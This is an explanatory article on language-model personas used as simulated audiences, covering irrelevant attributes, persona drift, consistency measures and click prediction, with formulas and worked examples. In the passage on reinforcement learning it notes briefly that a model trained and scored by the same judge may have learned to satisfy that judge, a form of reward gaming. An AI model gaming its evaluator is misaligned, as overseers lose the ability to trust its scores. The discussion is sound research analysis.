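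The comment praises the review and says it is fascinating how AI is changing smartphones, especially for someone who is always looking for new tech and "easy ways to maximize efficiency". It ends, "Tech like this could really shake up the stock market for tech companies!"

Of the persona's details, only the love of technology is very relevant to a phone review. The response also included the interest in shares, and probably the interest in easy money, which seems to have become an interest in efficiency. The news and the websites had no visible effect. The remark about shares doesn't help the reviewer, because it concerns neither the phone nor the video.

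Real viewers also digress, and SimTube's raters found real comments less relevant than generated ones. But a real digression is at least evidence of what one viewer was thinking. This generated digression comes from an invented character in Persona-Chat, so it doesn't show whether people who watch phone reviews think about share prices.

### How the stock market got in

Hung and colleagues attribute such details to personas that were less relevant to the video. That doesn't fully explain this case, because the persona explicitly includes a love of new technology. A persona can suit a video overall but still contain irrelevant sentences. Several features of the system could have turned those sentences into a remark about shares.

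SimTube ranks and retrieves whole personas, so in one documented case a persona that matched on technology also brought a sentence about the stock market into the prompt. The model would probably have been much less likely to mention shares without that sentence, but Hung and colleagues did not test this by removing it.

The prompt for writing comments may also encourage the model to display the persona. This is an inference, because the paper prints the prompt for describing video frames but not this one. It is plausible because Impressona's examples tied each piece of advice to an attribute, and its feedback then did the same. The persona behind the greetings from Nashville also includes, after the usual facts about the viewer, a statement that the viewer has the "opposite idea to this video" and will leave a different comment, which reads like an instruction. The video was about visiting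 a graduate school and exploring bars in New York. The persona was committed to the environment, and the comment asked for a discussion of sustainable travel. The instruction to disagree may have led the model to use an unrelated attribute as a basis for disagreement.

Finally, the model seems to have no indication of which attributes matter for the video. *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that Persona-Chat and similar datasets don't record which facts about a character influence which reply. The model therefore receives five sentences of apparently equal importance. This may lead to irrelevant remarks, though that is again an inference.

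An experiment could separate these explanations by collecting, say, 100 comments on the same video under each of four conditions: the full persona, the persona without the sentences about money and shares, the persona with a weaker instruction to play the role, and the persona with a note that only the interest in technology matters. Hung and colleagues compared whole personas with no personas, so their results can't show how much each cause contributes.

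### Measuring the effect of one attribute

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured what single attributes do to a model's answers. They give the model a one-sentence persona, a situation and two options, A and B. They then change the value of one attribute, such as how much risk the person accepts, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. For each version they compute the log odds of the answer:

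z = ln p(A) − ln p(B)

The effect of the attribute is the difference between the two values of z. Suppose a model has to choose which comment a viewer would leave under the phone review, where A is about share prices and B is about the camera. In this invented example, it gives A a probability of 0.25 if the viewer follows the stock market and 0.10 if the viewer doesn't. The effect is

ln(0.25 / 0.75) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −1.10 + 2.20 = 1.10

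An effect of 1.10 means that the attribute triples the odds of the comment about share prices. An attribute with no influence has an effect of 0. The logarithm puts attributes with different starting points on the same scale. A rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.75 also triples the odds, so its effect is also 1.10.

A forced choice can't detect the problem seen in SimTube, a stray remark at the end of an otherwise useful comment. Someone testing a simulated audience could instead apply the same formula to counts of comments. If 25 of 100 comments mention share prices when the persona includes the attribute, and 10 of 100 do when it doesn't, the effect is again 1.10.

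Zhou and colleagues measured 57 attributes in this way, from religious belief to sleep quality, in small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested whether a pattern of effects from one setting holds in another, and found that rewording the prompt often changed the pattern. In one test they described the persona in the third person, as the "profile of the respondent", and changed the wording around it. In all six pairs of models they tested, a pattern learned under the new wording predicted answers to new questions significantly better than the old pattern did, even after they rescaled the old one to allow for effects that were stronger or weaker overall.

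This change is easy to miss. The patterns consist of multipliers, which show how much each attribute's effect grew or shrank when a model received further training. Suppose that under one wording the multiplier is 1.1 for an interest in shares and 0.9 for an interest in news, and that under another wording they are the other way round. A common measure of similarity gives

(1.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1.1² + 0.9²) = 0.98

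although the two attributes have swapped places. The real patterns had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 before and after rewording, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the researchers subtracted the average that all the attributes shared.

Other changes did less harm. When only the examples in the prompt changed, the old pattern was still useful in four of the six pairs. A builder who has found that a hobby doesn't affect the comments should check again after rewriting the prompt, but may have less need to after only replacing an example.

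An attribute's effect also depends on what else is in the persona. In base models, a trait inside a full profile kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. A long profile could therefore weaken the effect of relevant details as well as irrelevant ones. Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether the drop came from the meaning of the other details or from the length of the prompt.

A strong persona effect does not show that a model simulates people well. In six of eight comparisons on US survey questions, the version of a model that responded more to personas matched real answers less closely. That version had always received more training, which may explain the worse match. Correcting its overall confidence removed nearly all of the difference.

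### Names and favourite colours

People can disagree about whether an attribute is relevant to a comment, but there is less room for disagreement in mathematics, where a person's favourite colour has no bearing on the solution to an equation. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used such clear cases to test nine open-weight models from 2024 on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

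Researchers have proposed three criteria for personas. A persona with expertise in the subject should do at least as well as the model without a persona. Irrelevant attributes should make no difference. Relevant ones, such as education, should change the results in the expected direction. They call the last criterion fidelity, though here it concerns correct answers, not resemblance to real people.

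For irrelevant attributes, they gave the model one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and scored it by the worst result:

robustness = min over irrelevant personas p of [accuracy with p − accuracy without a persona]

If a model gets 80% of the questions right without a persona, and 81%, 79% and 74% with three different names, its robustness is −6 points, where 0 is a perfect score.

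Irrelevant persona details reduced accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. They had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and on whether the persona contained a name or a colour, and the effect was mostly harmful. Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the problem a little, since at least one will usually score below the baseline by chance. But irrelevant personas also reduced accuracy significantly in an analysis that did not single out the worst one. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

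The relevant attributes had modest effects. Each step up in education raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and each step towards a more specialised expert raised it by 0.8. Expert personas matched or beat the baseline in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Adding a name to make an expert more lifelike could lower accuracy by more than the expertise raises it, although an average gain and a worst-case loss aren't directly comparable.

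Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to prevent the losses by changing the prompt. In one version, they told the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of its answer. In another, they had it answer without a persona, then revise the answer in the role. Both versions helped the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but tended to make the smaller ones worse. Answering first also weakened the intended effect of relevant attributes, probably because the model stayed close to its original answer. A similar two-step prompt for video comments might remove the remark about shares, but it might also remove what distinguished the viewer from the no-persona baseline.

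All of these tasks had correct answers, unlike commenting on a video. A model has made a mistake if a persona's favourite colour changes its answer to an equation, but the persona may be working as intended if the colour changes a comment on a kitchen makeover. Each persona in the tests also had a single attribute, while SimTube's viewer had five. The results are good evidence that models don't reliably ignore irrelevant details, but the 30-point figure doesn't measure how much worse those details make audience feedback.

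### Whether more detail helps

A builder who sees flat or generic comments may want to add detail to the personas. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested whether richer personas make simulated people more distinct. They began with personas that gave only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a personal background.

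Each persona answered the same questions about subjects such as advertising, website design and lifestyle. The researchers recorded the model's internal state as it answered, producing one vector per persona, and calculated the average distance between the vectors. A larger distance would mean the personas were more distinct. Adding attributes reduced the distance from 14.38 to 5.90, or by 59%, in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and other models showed the same trend. Rephrasing the personas made little difference. Making them longer without adding attributes had no consistent effect, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the decrease.

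Training as an assistant made the problem worse. The distance fell by 55% in the instruction-tuned version of the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, compared with 29% in the base version.

However, a distance inside a model doesn't establish that the comments it writes differ. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore also had personas predict whether companies' tweets and marketing emails would get high or low engagement, meaning audience response. Across industries, personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time. Detailed customer profiles were right 52.7% of the time if a model had written them and 50.7% if experts had defined them. For the emails alone, the simple personas reached 70% and the model-written profiles 58.6%.

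This comparison varied the content of the personas as well as the amount of detail. The customer profiles described a brand's typical buyers, who may have differed from the people who saw a tweet. A fairer test would add details to the simple personas one at a time. The researchers did search for good combinations of attributes. Education and gender worked relatively well together, for example, while political identity and income often did harm when combined with other attributes. The number of attributes is therefore a poor guide to how well a persona will work.

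Other studies found that more detail helps. In the study by Park and colleagues, two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers much better than demographics did. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study by Xie and colleagues in which adding attributes made simulated survey answers more realistic. The interviews contain facts about the person whose answers the model has to predict, whereas a customer profile contains plausible facts about nobody in particular, so adding more of them doesn't bring the model closer to any real customer. This difference may explain much of the conflict between the findings, although the studies also used different tasks and measures.

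A long persona can still lack a fact that matters to the answer. Su and colleagues took 300 questions from the sitcoms *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office* that ask a character to make a choice, such as whether to join a band. Annotators who knew the scene, the character's age and gender, and the relationship between the two speakers listed up to five further facts that would probably decide the answer. The final lists averaged 3.5 facts per question.

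About a quarter of these facts concerned relationships, such as how much two people trust each other, and only 6% were attributes such as income or occupation. That percentage is low partly because age and gender were already given. Even so, a list of demographics would have missed most of what the annotators considered important. For a cook's video, a comparable relationship fact might be whether the viewer has followed her for years or just found the channel.

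Language models were only moderately good at finding the same facts. Su and colleagues report that agreement with the annotators rises and then falls as models get larger. This pattern concerns model size, not the amount of detail in a persona, so it isn't evidence for an ideal persona length. It also depends on comparing different model families. Agreement rose with size between the two Qwen models, from an F1 score of 0.39 to 0.47, but fell between the two Llama models, from 0.40 to 0.31.

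Su and colleagues conclude that a persona should contain the few facts that a particular situation requires. They have not yet tested whether supplying those facts makes the simulated answers more accurate.

### What a model adds when it writes the persona

Many builders leave the extra details to a language model, which can turn an age and an occupation into a life story. These details tend to push the responses in a particular direction, even if they look like harmless background. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open-weight models to generate roughly a million personas and compared four kinds, each with more model-written text than the last.

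| Persona | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Census data | Nothing: age, sex, race and state came from official statistics |
| Objective table | Measurable facts such as income and education, chosen from fixed categories |
| Subjective table | Also open-ended entries such as politics and leisure |
| Free description | A portrait in whatever form the model liked |

Li and colleagues then had the personas vote in simulated US presidential elections. In a simulation of 2024 with Llama 3.1 70B, the personas from census data came closest to the real result. The more persona detail the model had written, the further the vote moved towards the Democrats, and the personas with free descriptions gave them every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift. In a separate test, Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right, so the direction depends partly on the model.

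The personas also became more positive and subjective as the models wrote more of their content. The free descriptions often contained words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues suggest that this cheerfulness helps explain the skewed votes, but they did not test this by rewriting the personas in a neutral tone.

The same thing happened with everyday preferences. Personas with more model-written text were more likely to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers* and an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one. Li and colleagues show that the model-written text changes the preferences, but they had no answers from real people to these questions, so they can't show which version is more accurate. A cook whose simulated viewers are all proud of their families and communities will probably get warmer comments than her real viewers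 would write, even if she never asked for warmth.

Irrelevance is also related to an older worry that simulated people are caricatures, which exaggerate the features that set a person or group apart. Fröhling and colleagues trace this worry to work from 2023, including a paper by Cheng, Piccardi and Yang on recognising caricature in simulations. The oversized gaps that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found between simulated groups are an example of this exaggeration.

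An exaggerated comment can still be relevant. A student who asks about the price under every cooking video is a caricature, but the question is reasonable. The viewer who brings share prices into a phone review makes an irrelevant comment and is also something of a caricature, since people interested in the stock market don't mention it on every occasion. Removing irrelevant persona attributes would fix the second viewer's comment but not the student's.

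### Choosing attributes for each question

The obvious remedy is to give the model only the attributes that matter for the task. Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of choosing those attributes. Six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters predicted the answers to 20 questions from each of four surveys, two from Germany and two from the United States. For each question, every method picked five attributes from the respondents' other answers.

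| Method | What it picks |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The answers most strongly correlated with the answer to be predicted |
| Feature importance | The answers that a standard statistical model relies on most |
| Similarity of meaning | The questions closest in meaning to the one to be predicted |
| Response variation | The questions on which people differ most, whatever the task |
| Model's selection | The five questions a language model considers most important |
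| Model's scores | The five questions a language model rates highest, one at a time |

The researchers compared the simulated answers with the real ones by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Choosing attributes by correlation or feature importance gave the best results. Every method did better on average than using no persona, but letting a language model choose the attributes did worse than the two statistical methods, even though the model also has to use them. The models' choices also varied between repeated runs. The largest Llama model was the most consistent, but its most frequent choice appeared in only 58% of runs on average.

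Selecting attributes by correlation also worked better than selecting them by similarity of meaning, which SimTube uses to retrieve personas. An interest in new technology is close in meaning to a phone review, but it may not predict what a viewer will say about the phone. How long the viewer keeps a phone before replacing it might be a better predictor. SimTube selects whole personas for comments, while Fröhling and colleagues selected single attributes for survey answers, so this result is only a reason to test another retrieval method.

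Personas were most useful for questions on which real people disagree. For questions without a natural order of answers, Fröhling and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of people who give each answer and n is the number of possible answers. If people split evenly between two answers, H is 1, and if 95% choose one of them, H is 0.29. Predictions were better with personas when disagreement was high and better without them when it was low. The researchers suggest that a model's default answer already resembles the majority view, so a persona can add noise when nearly everyone agrees. If so, the cook would gain more from personas when she asks how hot the soup should be than when she asks whether the sound is too quiet.

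Earlier work also supports short, well-chosen personas. Fröhling and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Hwang, Majumder and Tandon in which three of a person's past opinions, chosen for their similarity to the question, worked as well as the person's demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined.

Fröhling and colleagues compared six methods of selecting attributes, but always selected five and did not include personas with five random attributes or with all of them. Their results therefore show that some selection methods are better than others, but not that selecting attributes is better than giving the model all of them. They also measured the answers of a whole population, so a good score doesn't mean that the model predicted individuals correctly.

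Applying the best method to video comments is harder, because it requires real answers from people whose attributes are known. A creator who has surveyed her viewers could check which habits correlate with which complaints. Without such data she has to guess which details matter, and she may do no better than the language models did. She can still delete a sentence that may be irrelevant from a persona, generate a new batch of comments and see what changes. That would show her whether the sentence about the stock market produces the remarks about share prices, but not whether her real viewers care about the stock market.

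## Why simulated audience members contradict themselves

Viewers of the same video should sometimes disagree. If the retired school cook finds the soup too salty and the student wants more salt, their comments may reflect a real difference in taste. But if the cook demands exact measures in his comment and then tells the creator to season by feel when she replies, she can't tell which opinion belongs to the viewer she described. Neither opinion is then much use to her.

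Some simulated viewers depart from their persona in their first response, while others do so gradually over a conversation, which is called persona drift. Most research on the subject uses conversations, so it applies more to chatting with a simulated viewer than to reading single comments.

### The viewer from Nashville

The SimTube comment with the greetings from Nashville doesn't match its persona. The viewer was supposed to have the "opposite idea" to a video about a graduate school and bars in New York, but the comment begins, "Love the diversity of experiences you shared", and then discusses sustainable travel. Hung and colleagues list it among their confusing examples.

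The prompt's demands are hard to meet in one comment. The persona ends with an instruction to express opposition, but the rest describes someone with a reason to like the video, since the viewer works at a university and the video is partly about one. The video also makes no claim to oppose, and the opposite of touring a campus and some bars could be staying at home, choosing another city or disliking bars. The model was also told to write a typical YouTube comment, and some of the real examples in the prompt may have been friendly. The comment partly meets each demand by praising the creator and expressing a mild reservation based on the viewer's concern for the environment, the only attribute that could supply one.

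The comment doesn't contradict itself, because a person can enjoy a travel video and still worry about the environment. It only contradicts the persona.

SimTube could produce real objections when the video offered something to object to. Under the video about sending garlic bread to the edge of space, one comment began "Interesting experiment" but called such stunts "a bit frivolous" given the planet's problems. Raters gave it 5.54 for helpfulness, more than two friendlier generated comments under the same video (4.75 and 5.14), though they found it less believable than either. A builder who wants a critical viewer would therefore do better to write the objection into the persona, such as a dislike of short plane trips, than to ask for the opposite idea.

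### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, define three measures of consistency. In each, another language model judges two texts, giving 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not.

Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of a simulated person's T lines r with the persona P:

(1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ)

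One persona, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery there. In his first line, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue organisation. The judge marked two of his five lines as contradicting the persona, so the conversation scored 0.6.

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with everything the person has already said:

(1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ)

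The sum starts at the second line. Each line's score is the minimum over all earlier lines i, so a conflict with any one of them makes the score 0. If the student in the soup example says she has no freezer and later says she froze half the soup, the second statement scores 0, even if her persona never mentions a freezer.

Q&A consistency uses K questions about the persona, which the model answers at each point in the conversation. The score is the share of answers that match the correct ones:

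(1/(TK)) Σ Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

Here aₖ is the correct answer to question k, and âₜₖ is the model's answer after line t. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a patient with social anxiety who starts expressing enthusiasm for large gatherings. The model would then give the wrong answer when asked how comfortable the patient is in company, even if no single line openly contradicted the persona.

A simulated person can stay consistent with its own earlier lines while contradicting its persona. Ethan's second line describes a cliff rescue, which fits his first line but not his persona. In longer conversations, two of the models tested became less consistent with their personas but more consistent with their own earlier lines. The researchers suggest this is because false statements tend to agree with one another. A creator who only checks whether a simulated viewer's replies agree with each other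 could therefore miss that they don't fit the viewer's persona.

### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues tested three small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, as chat partners, as students with particular learning styles and as therapy patients. The chat personas came from Li and colleagues' model-written collection. The conversations were 10 to 60 lines long and totaled about 39,000 lines. The prompts already included reminders to stay in role.

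The researchers checked the judge, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, by having 30 people rate the consistency of sample lines. Its ratings matched theirs 80% of the time according to the paper's table and 77% according to its text. People agreed with one another slightly less often, at 73% or 69%. The judge was least reliable on Q&A consistency in open-ended chat, where its ratings matched people's 50% of the time.

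The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote lines, the judge scored how well each one fitted the persona, and the training made high-scoring lines more likely. For comparison, they tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations. The table shows average prompt-to-line consistency.

| Role | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
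|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Therapy patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning reduced inconsistency by over 55%. This figure seems to refer to the chat partner, whose consistency score rose by 58.5%. If inconsistency is measured as the share of lines that contradict the persona, it fell by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. Imitation worked just as well as reinforcement learning for the chat partner.

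The same judge provided both the training signal and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. A small check by human raters supported the improvement, but the judge made mistakes. In one conversation, its explanations described all five of a student's lines as fitting the persona, yet it marked three of them as not fitting, so a student who stayed in character scored 0.4.

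Larger models did not solve the problem for every role. In a smaller test without extra training, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored at least 0.97 as chat partners but only 0.46 and 0.64 as patients. Simulated patients tend to recover after a few kind words from the therapist. A simulated critic might give in just as quickly when a creator defends her video, which would make the critic's later replies a poor test of her argument.

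### Some personas are harder to keep

What a persona is about also affects how reliably a model expresses it. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open-weight models personas based on happiness, occupation, personality or political views. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and replied to open questions with and without a follow-up. GPT-4o judged which traits the free-text responses showed.

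The researchers measured consistency with normalised entropy, where 0 means that all responses showed the same trait. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, average entropy was 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics.

The inconsistency figure for politics is high partly because some responses don't mention politics. The researchers treated a response that showed no clear trait as if it were divided equally between the options, so a persona that never mentions politics scores as badly as one that keeps changing sides. One of the open questions was about music preferences, and few people would bring up economic policy in their answer. This kind of inconsistency is often desirable in a simulated audience, since a viewer who brought politics into unrelated comments would be worse.

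The models were more consistent in surveys, essays and posts than in conversation. In conversation, they expressed the traits in their personas no more consistently than traits the personas didn't specify. A follow-up question made them slightly more consistent, probably because a second reply gave them more room to show the persona. These conversations had only two replies, so they were too short to show much drift from the persona.

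Antagonistic and careless personas were especially hard to maintain. Without other instructions, the models tended to come across as happy, agreeable, conscientious and open. This matches the experience of the writer whose "mean" reviewer stayed polite.

### Saying it and showing it

A model can stop acting out its persona in a conversation while still describing the persona correctly. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, played students with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Each student talked to a friend about the school day for nine exchanges. After every three exchanges, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire about itself, and the researchers kept the questionnaire out of the conversation. Three models that had not seen the persona rated the symptoms visible in the last three exchanges.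 Both scores ran from 0 to 36.

For students with strong symptoms, the self-descriptions changed by only 0.1 points between the first and last questionnaires, but the ratings of their behaviour fell by 4.0. For students with moderate symptoms, the behaviour ratings fell by 2.8. When the researchers replaced the friend's free conversation with fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, the behaviour ratings fell by only 0.1 in both groups.

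The apparent drift may have another explanation. The questionnaire asked about every symptom each time, but the raters could score only what the student said. If the friend starts asking about lunch, the student has fewer chances to mention losing focus in a lecture. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues therefore caution that lower ratings don't prove the model had lost the persona.

A creator faces the same practical problem in either case. If she asks the simulated student whether money is still tight, the answer will probably be yes, even if the student's last several replies ignored prices. She would learn more by asking the student to choose between two shopping lists.

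The researchers also compared how much the personas varied between separate conversations. Self-description scores had a standard deviation of 5.04 for students with moderate symptoms and 1.79 for those with strong ones. Students with mild symptoms fell between the two, mainly because of a few extreme results. The researchers suggest that the models' training data contains many accounts of diagnosed ADHD and of ordinary school life, but few of cases in between.

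Part of the spread may simply come from models disagreeing about what "moderate" means, even if each model is consistent. The figures combine five models and three ways of writing the persona, and "sometimes" is more open to interpretation than "frequently". Real people with moderate symptoms also vary from one situation to another. Whatever the cause, an audience of mildly interested or slightly annoyed viewers may be harder to reproduce than one of fans and haters.

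### Which reminders slow the drift

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether reminders could keep similar students in character. They ran 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

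The researchers compared three kinds of reminder. One repeated the full persona, and another told the model in two sentences to remember its persona. For the third, a separate model wrote specific instructions to correct symptoms that had become too weak or too strong since the first rating. Some reminders followed a fixed schedule, and others appeared only when the score had moved more than about four points from its starting value. Each reminder stayed in the prompt for one reply.

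| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instructions, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after the second rating, when the reminders could first have an effect. No reminder stopped the drift completely, and the two-sentence reminder made no significant difference for students with moderate symptoms.

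Sending reminders when the persona drifted worked no better overall than sending them on a schedule. The system can detect drift only after the persona has slipped. Slips were so frequent that, with either of the two fixed reminders, the system usually sent four or five, compared with three on the schedule. The effect of a reminder was also brief. When the full persona was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings with a reminder in between, and fell by 5.2 between ratings without one. This comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the periods without a reminder include the steep decline at the start. But it suggests that someone who relies on reminders should repeat them often.

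The result for the specific instructions is harder to interpret because the separate model was given the scores on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final result. It could therefore tell the student exactly what the raters would look for. A student who mentions being distracted because an instruction asked for it may satisfy the raters and still sound forced, and Leins and colleagues did not ask people whether the corrected students seemed more natural.

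A creator could do the equivalent by replacing "stay in character" with "you still haven't asked what the beans cost". That may keep the student on topic, but the question would then come from the creator.

### What pulls a persona off course

One explanation for drift is that the persona loses influence as the conversation grows and other text competes with it. Leins and colleagues cite research that found drift within eight rounds of conversation. Their results fit this explanation, since repeating the persona next to the latest message slowed the decline. But the stable questionnaire results show that the persona still influences the model's answers when a question calls for it. The explanation also can't account for Ethan or the viewer from Nashville, who departed from their personas in their first responses.

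Stereotypes may explain some of these early errors. Reusens and colleagues found that models fill in a persona's unspecified traits based on its other traits. For example, economists came across as more introverted than people in other occupations, and sad personas as less conscientious than happy ones. Ethan hikes, plays in a folk band and cares about the climate, interests that a model may associate more strongly with the Pacific Northwest than with Wisconsin. This association would have overridden a stated fact, which goes beyond what Reusens and colleagues observed. His chat partner had also asked what brought him "to this part of the world", which wrongly implied that he had moved there.

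A conversation partner can also change a persona more directly. Deborah, another of the simulated people, lives in West Virginia, but when her partner praised the parks of Duluth, Minnesota, she repeated the sentence word for word as if she lived there too. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, call this echoing. They reduced drift in three models by labelling every earlier message as the model's own or its partner's, and human raters found no echoing in the conversations with these labels. Such labels could help in simulated comment threads, where one persona replies to another and the model has to keep track of who said what.

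Simulated audience members may also contradict themselves because models fall back into the character of a helpful assistant, which their training gives them by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same questions in its default character and in 275 roles, such as a lawyer, a jester and a ghost. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it wrote its answers, and averaged them for each role.

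The Assistant Axis is the average for the normal assistant minus the average across the roles that the model fully adopted. If a is this vector and x is the activation vector for a response, the position of the response along the axis is

x · a / |a|

A higher value on the axis means the model is closer to its default character, the assistant. The axis closely matched the main direction in which the roles differed, so how much a role resembles the assistant seems to be the most important difference between them. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were near the other. When the researchers shifted the activations slightly away from the assistant, the models became more likely to take on a role completely. Without this shift, a model playing a lawyer would often still call itself a language model.

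The difficulty with unpleasant personas is consistent with a related analysis of traits, which found that calm, methodical and conscientious characters were close to the assistant, while flippant, petty and sarcastic ones were far from it. A sarcastic teenager in a simulated audience may therefore change more than a patient teacher if the model reverts to the assistant.

However, Lu and colleagues studied models that began as the normal assistant and drifted away from it, for example when a user was in emotional distress. They did not measure whether a model with an assigned persona drifts back towards the assistant, so applying their result to simulated viewers is an inference.

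A direct test would be to give a model two opposite personas, such as a careful, cheerful viewer and a careless, bitter one, and compare how they change over the same long conversation. If the persona loses influence, both viewers should become less distinctive. If the assistant's character replaces it, the bitter viewer should change much more than the cheerful one. The results for the students with ADHD don't distinguish between these explanations, because their symptoms were all far from the assistant's methodical manner and would fade under either one.

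### Too consistent to be a person

Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce a conversation with a perfect score for consistency with the persona. It simulates Anaís, a social work student from a Puerto Rican family in Chicago who likes to cook. Three of her five lines mention bridging cultural gaps, and all five begin either by describing her as an advocate or a student or by thanking her partner for taking an interest in her story. She never contradicts her persona, but she says little beyond restating it. The researchers also note that Llama's conversations were richer than those of a more consistent model, so higher consistency may mean less variety.

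Real people are less consistent than the persona Anaís. In the study by Park and colleagues, people changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. A persona that always gives the same answer may match the person's usual opinion, but it doesn't reflect the person's uncertainty.

People also change their minds during a conversation, as the sceptical live-stream viewer did when they ended up following the streamer. The simulated version stayed sceptical, which counts as better under prompt-to-line consistency. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise even justified changes. A simulated therapy patient who never improves would also count as consistent, but would be useless for testing whether the therapist's advice works.

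It would therefore make sense to keep the facts about a simulated viewer fixed but let her opinions change for good reason. If the student has no freezer at the start of a chat, she should not have one halfway through. But if the creator explains that dried lentils cost less than tinned ones, she should be able to drop her complaint about the price.

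## Do simulated readers predict what real readers do?

A simulated viewer can stay in character for a whole conversation and still prefer a title that real viewers would scroll past, so several studies from 2026 compare simulated audiences with records of how people responded. The results depend on what the personas contain. Ten invented demographic personas were worse than a generic reader at picking headlines, while personas built from shopping records appeared to help in a small set of tests. On headlines, a model trained on past clicks did much better than any model that was only prompted.

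### Ten personas against one generic reader

Between 2013 and 2015, the US website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same article on its visitors and recorded how often people clicked each one. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used these tests to compare a panel of ten personas with one generic reader. The personas include a 60-year-old man who gets his news from Facebook and cable television and distrusts hyped headlines, and a 22-year-old student who mostly uses YouTube. The prompt gave the model a persona and a headline and asked how likely "this exact person" was to click, from 0 to 1. The prompt for the generic reader also gave the model a role, "a typical U.S. social-media news reader in 2014", but no individual profile.

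Each headline received 30 scores in each condition, either three from each of the ten personas or 30 from the generic reader. The equal numbers matter because averaging more answers can improve a prediction even if the personas add nothing. Maiorano ranked the headlines in each test by their average score and compared this ranking with the real click rates, using Kendall's tau-b:

τ_b = (S − O) / √((S + O + Tₚ)(S + O + Tᵣ))

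S is the number of headline pairs that have the same order in the prediction and in the real click rates, and O is the number that have opposite orders. Tₚ is the number of pairs tied only in the prediction, and Tᵣ is the number tied only in the real click rates.

Suppose the cook tests three titles for her soup video, and 3% of viewers click the first, 2% the second and 1% the third. The simulated audience scores them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. It correctly ranks the first title above the other two but reverses the second and third, so S is 2, O is 1 and tau-b is 1/3, or about 0.33. If it had scored the second and third titles equally, S would be 2, O would be 0 and Tₚ would be 1, so tau-b would be 2/√6, or about 0.82. Tau-b is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and undefined if all three titles have the same score.

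| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, personas | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, generic reader | GPT-4.1, personas | GPT-4.1, generic reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tau-b | 0.082 | 0.336 | 0.088 | 0.345 |
| Picked the best headline | 39.1% | 54.8% | 42.0% | 61.7% |
| Picked the worst headline | 43.4% | 47.5% | 43.1% | 52.1% |
| Share of the possible gain in clicks | 46% | 59% | 47% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 produced almost no ties, so its tau-b values mean that the personas ordered about 54% of pairs correctly in an average test, and the generic reader about 67%. The last row shows how much of the possible gain, from the worst headline to the best, the chosen headline captured. The cook would capture half of that gain if she chose her second title.

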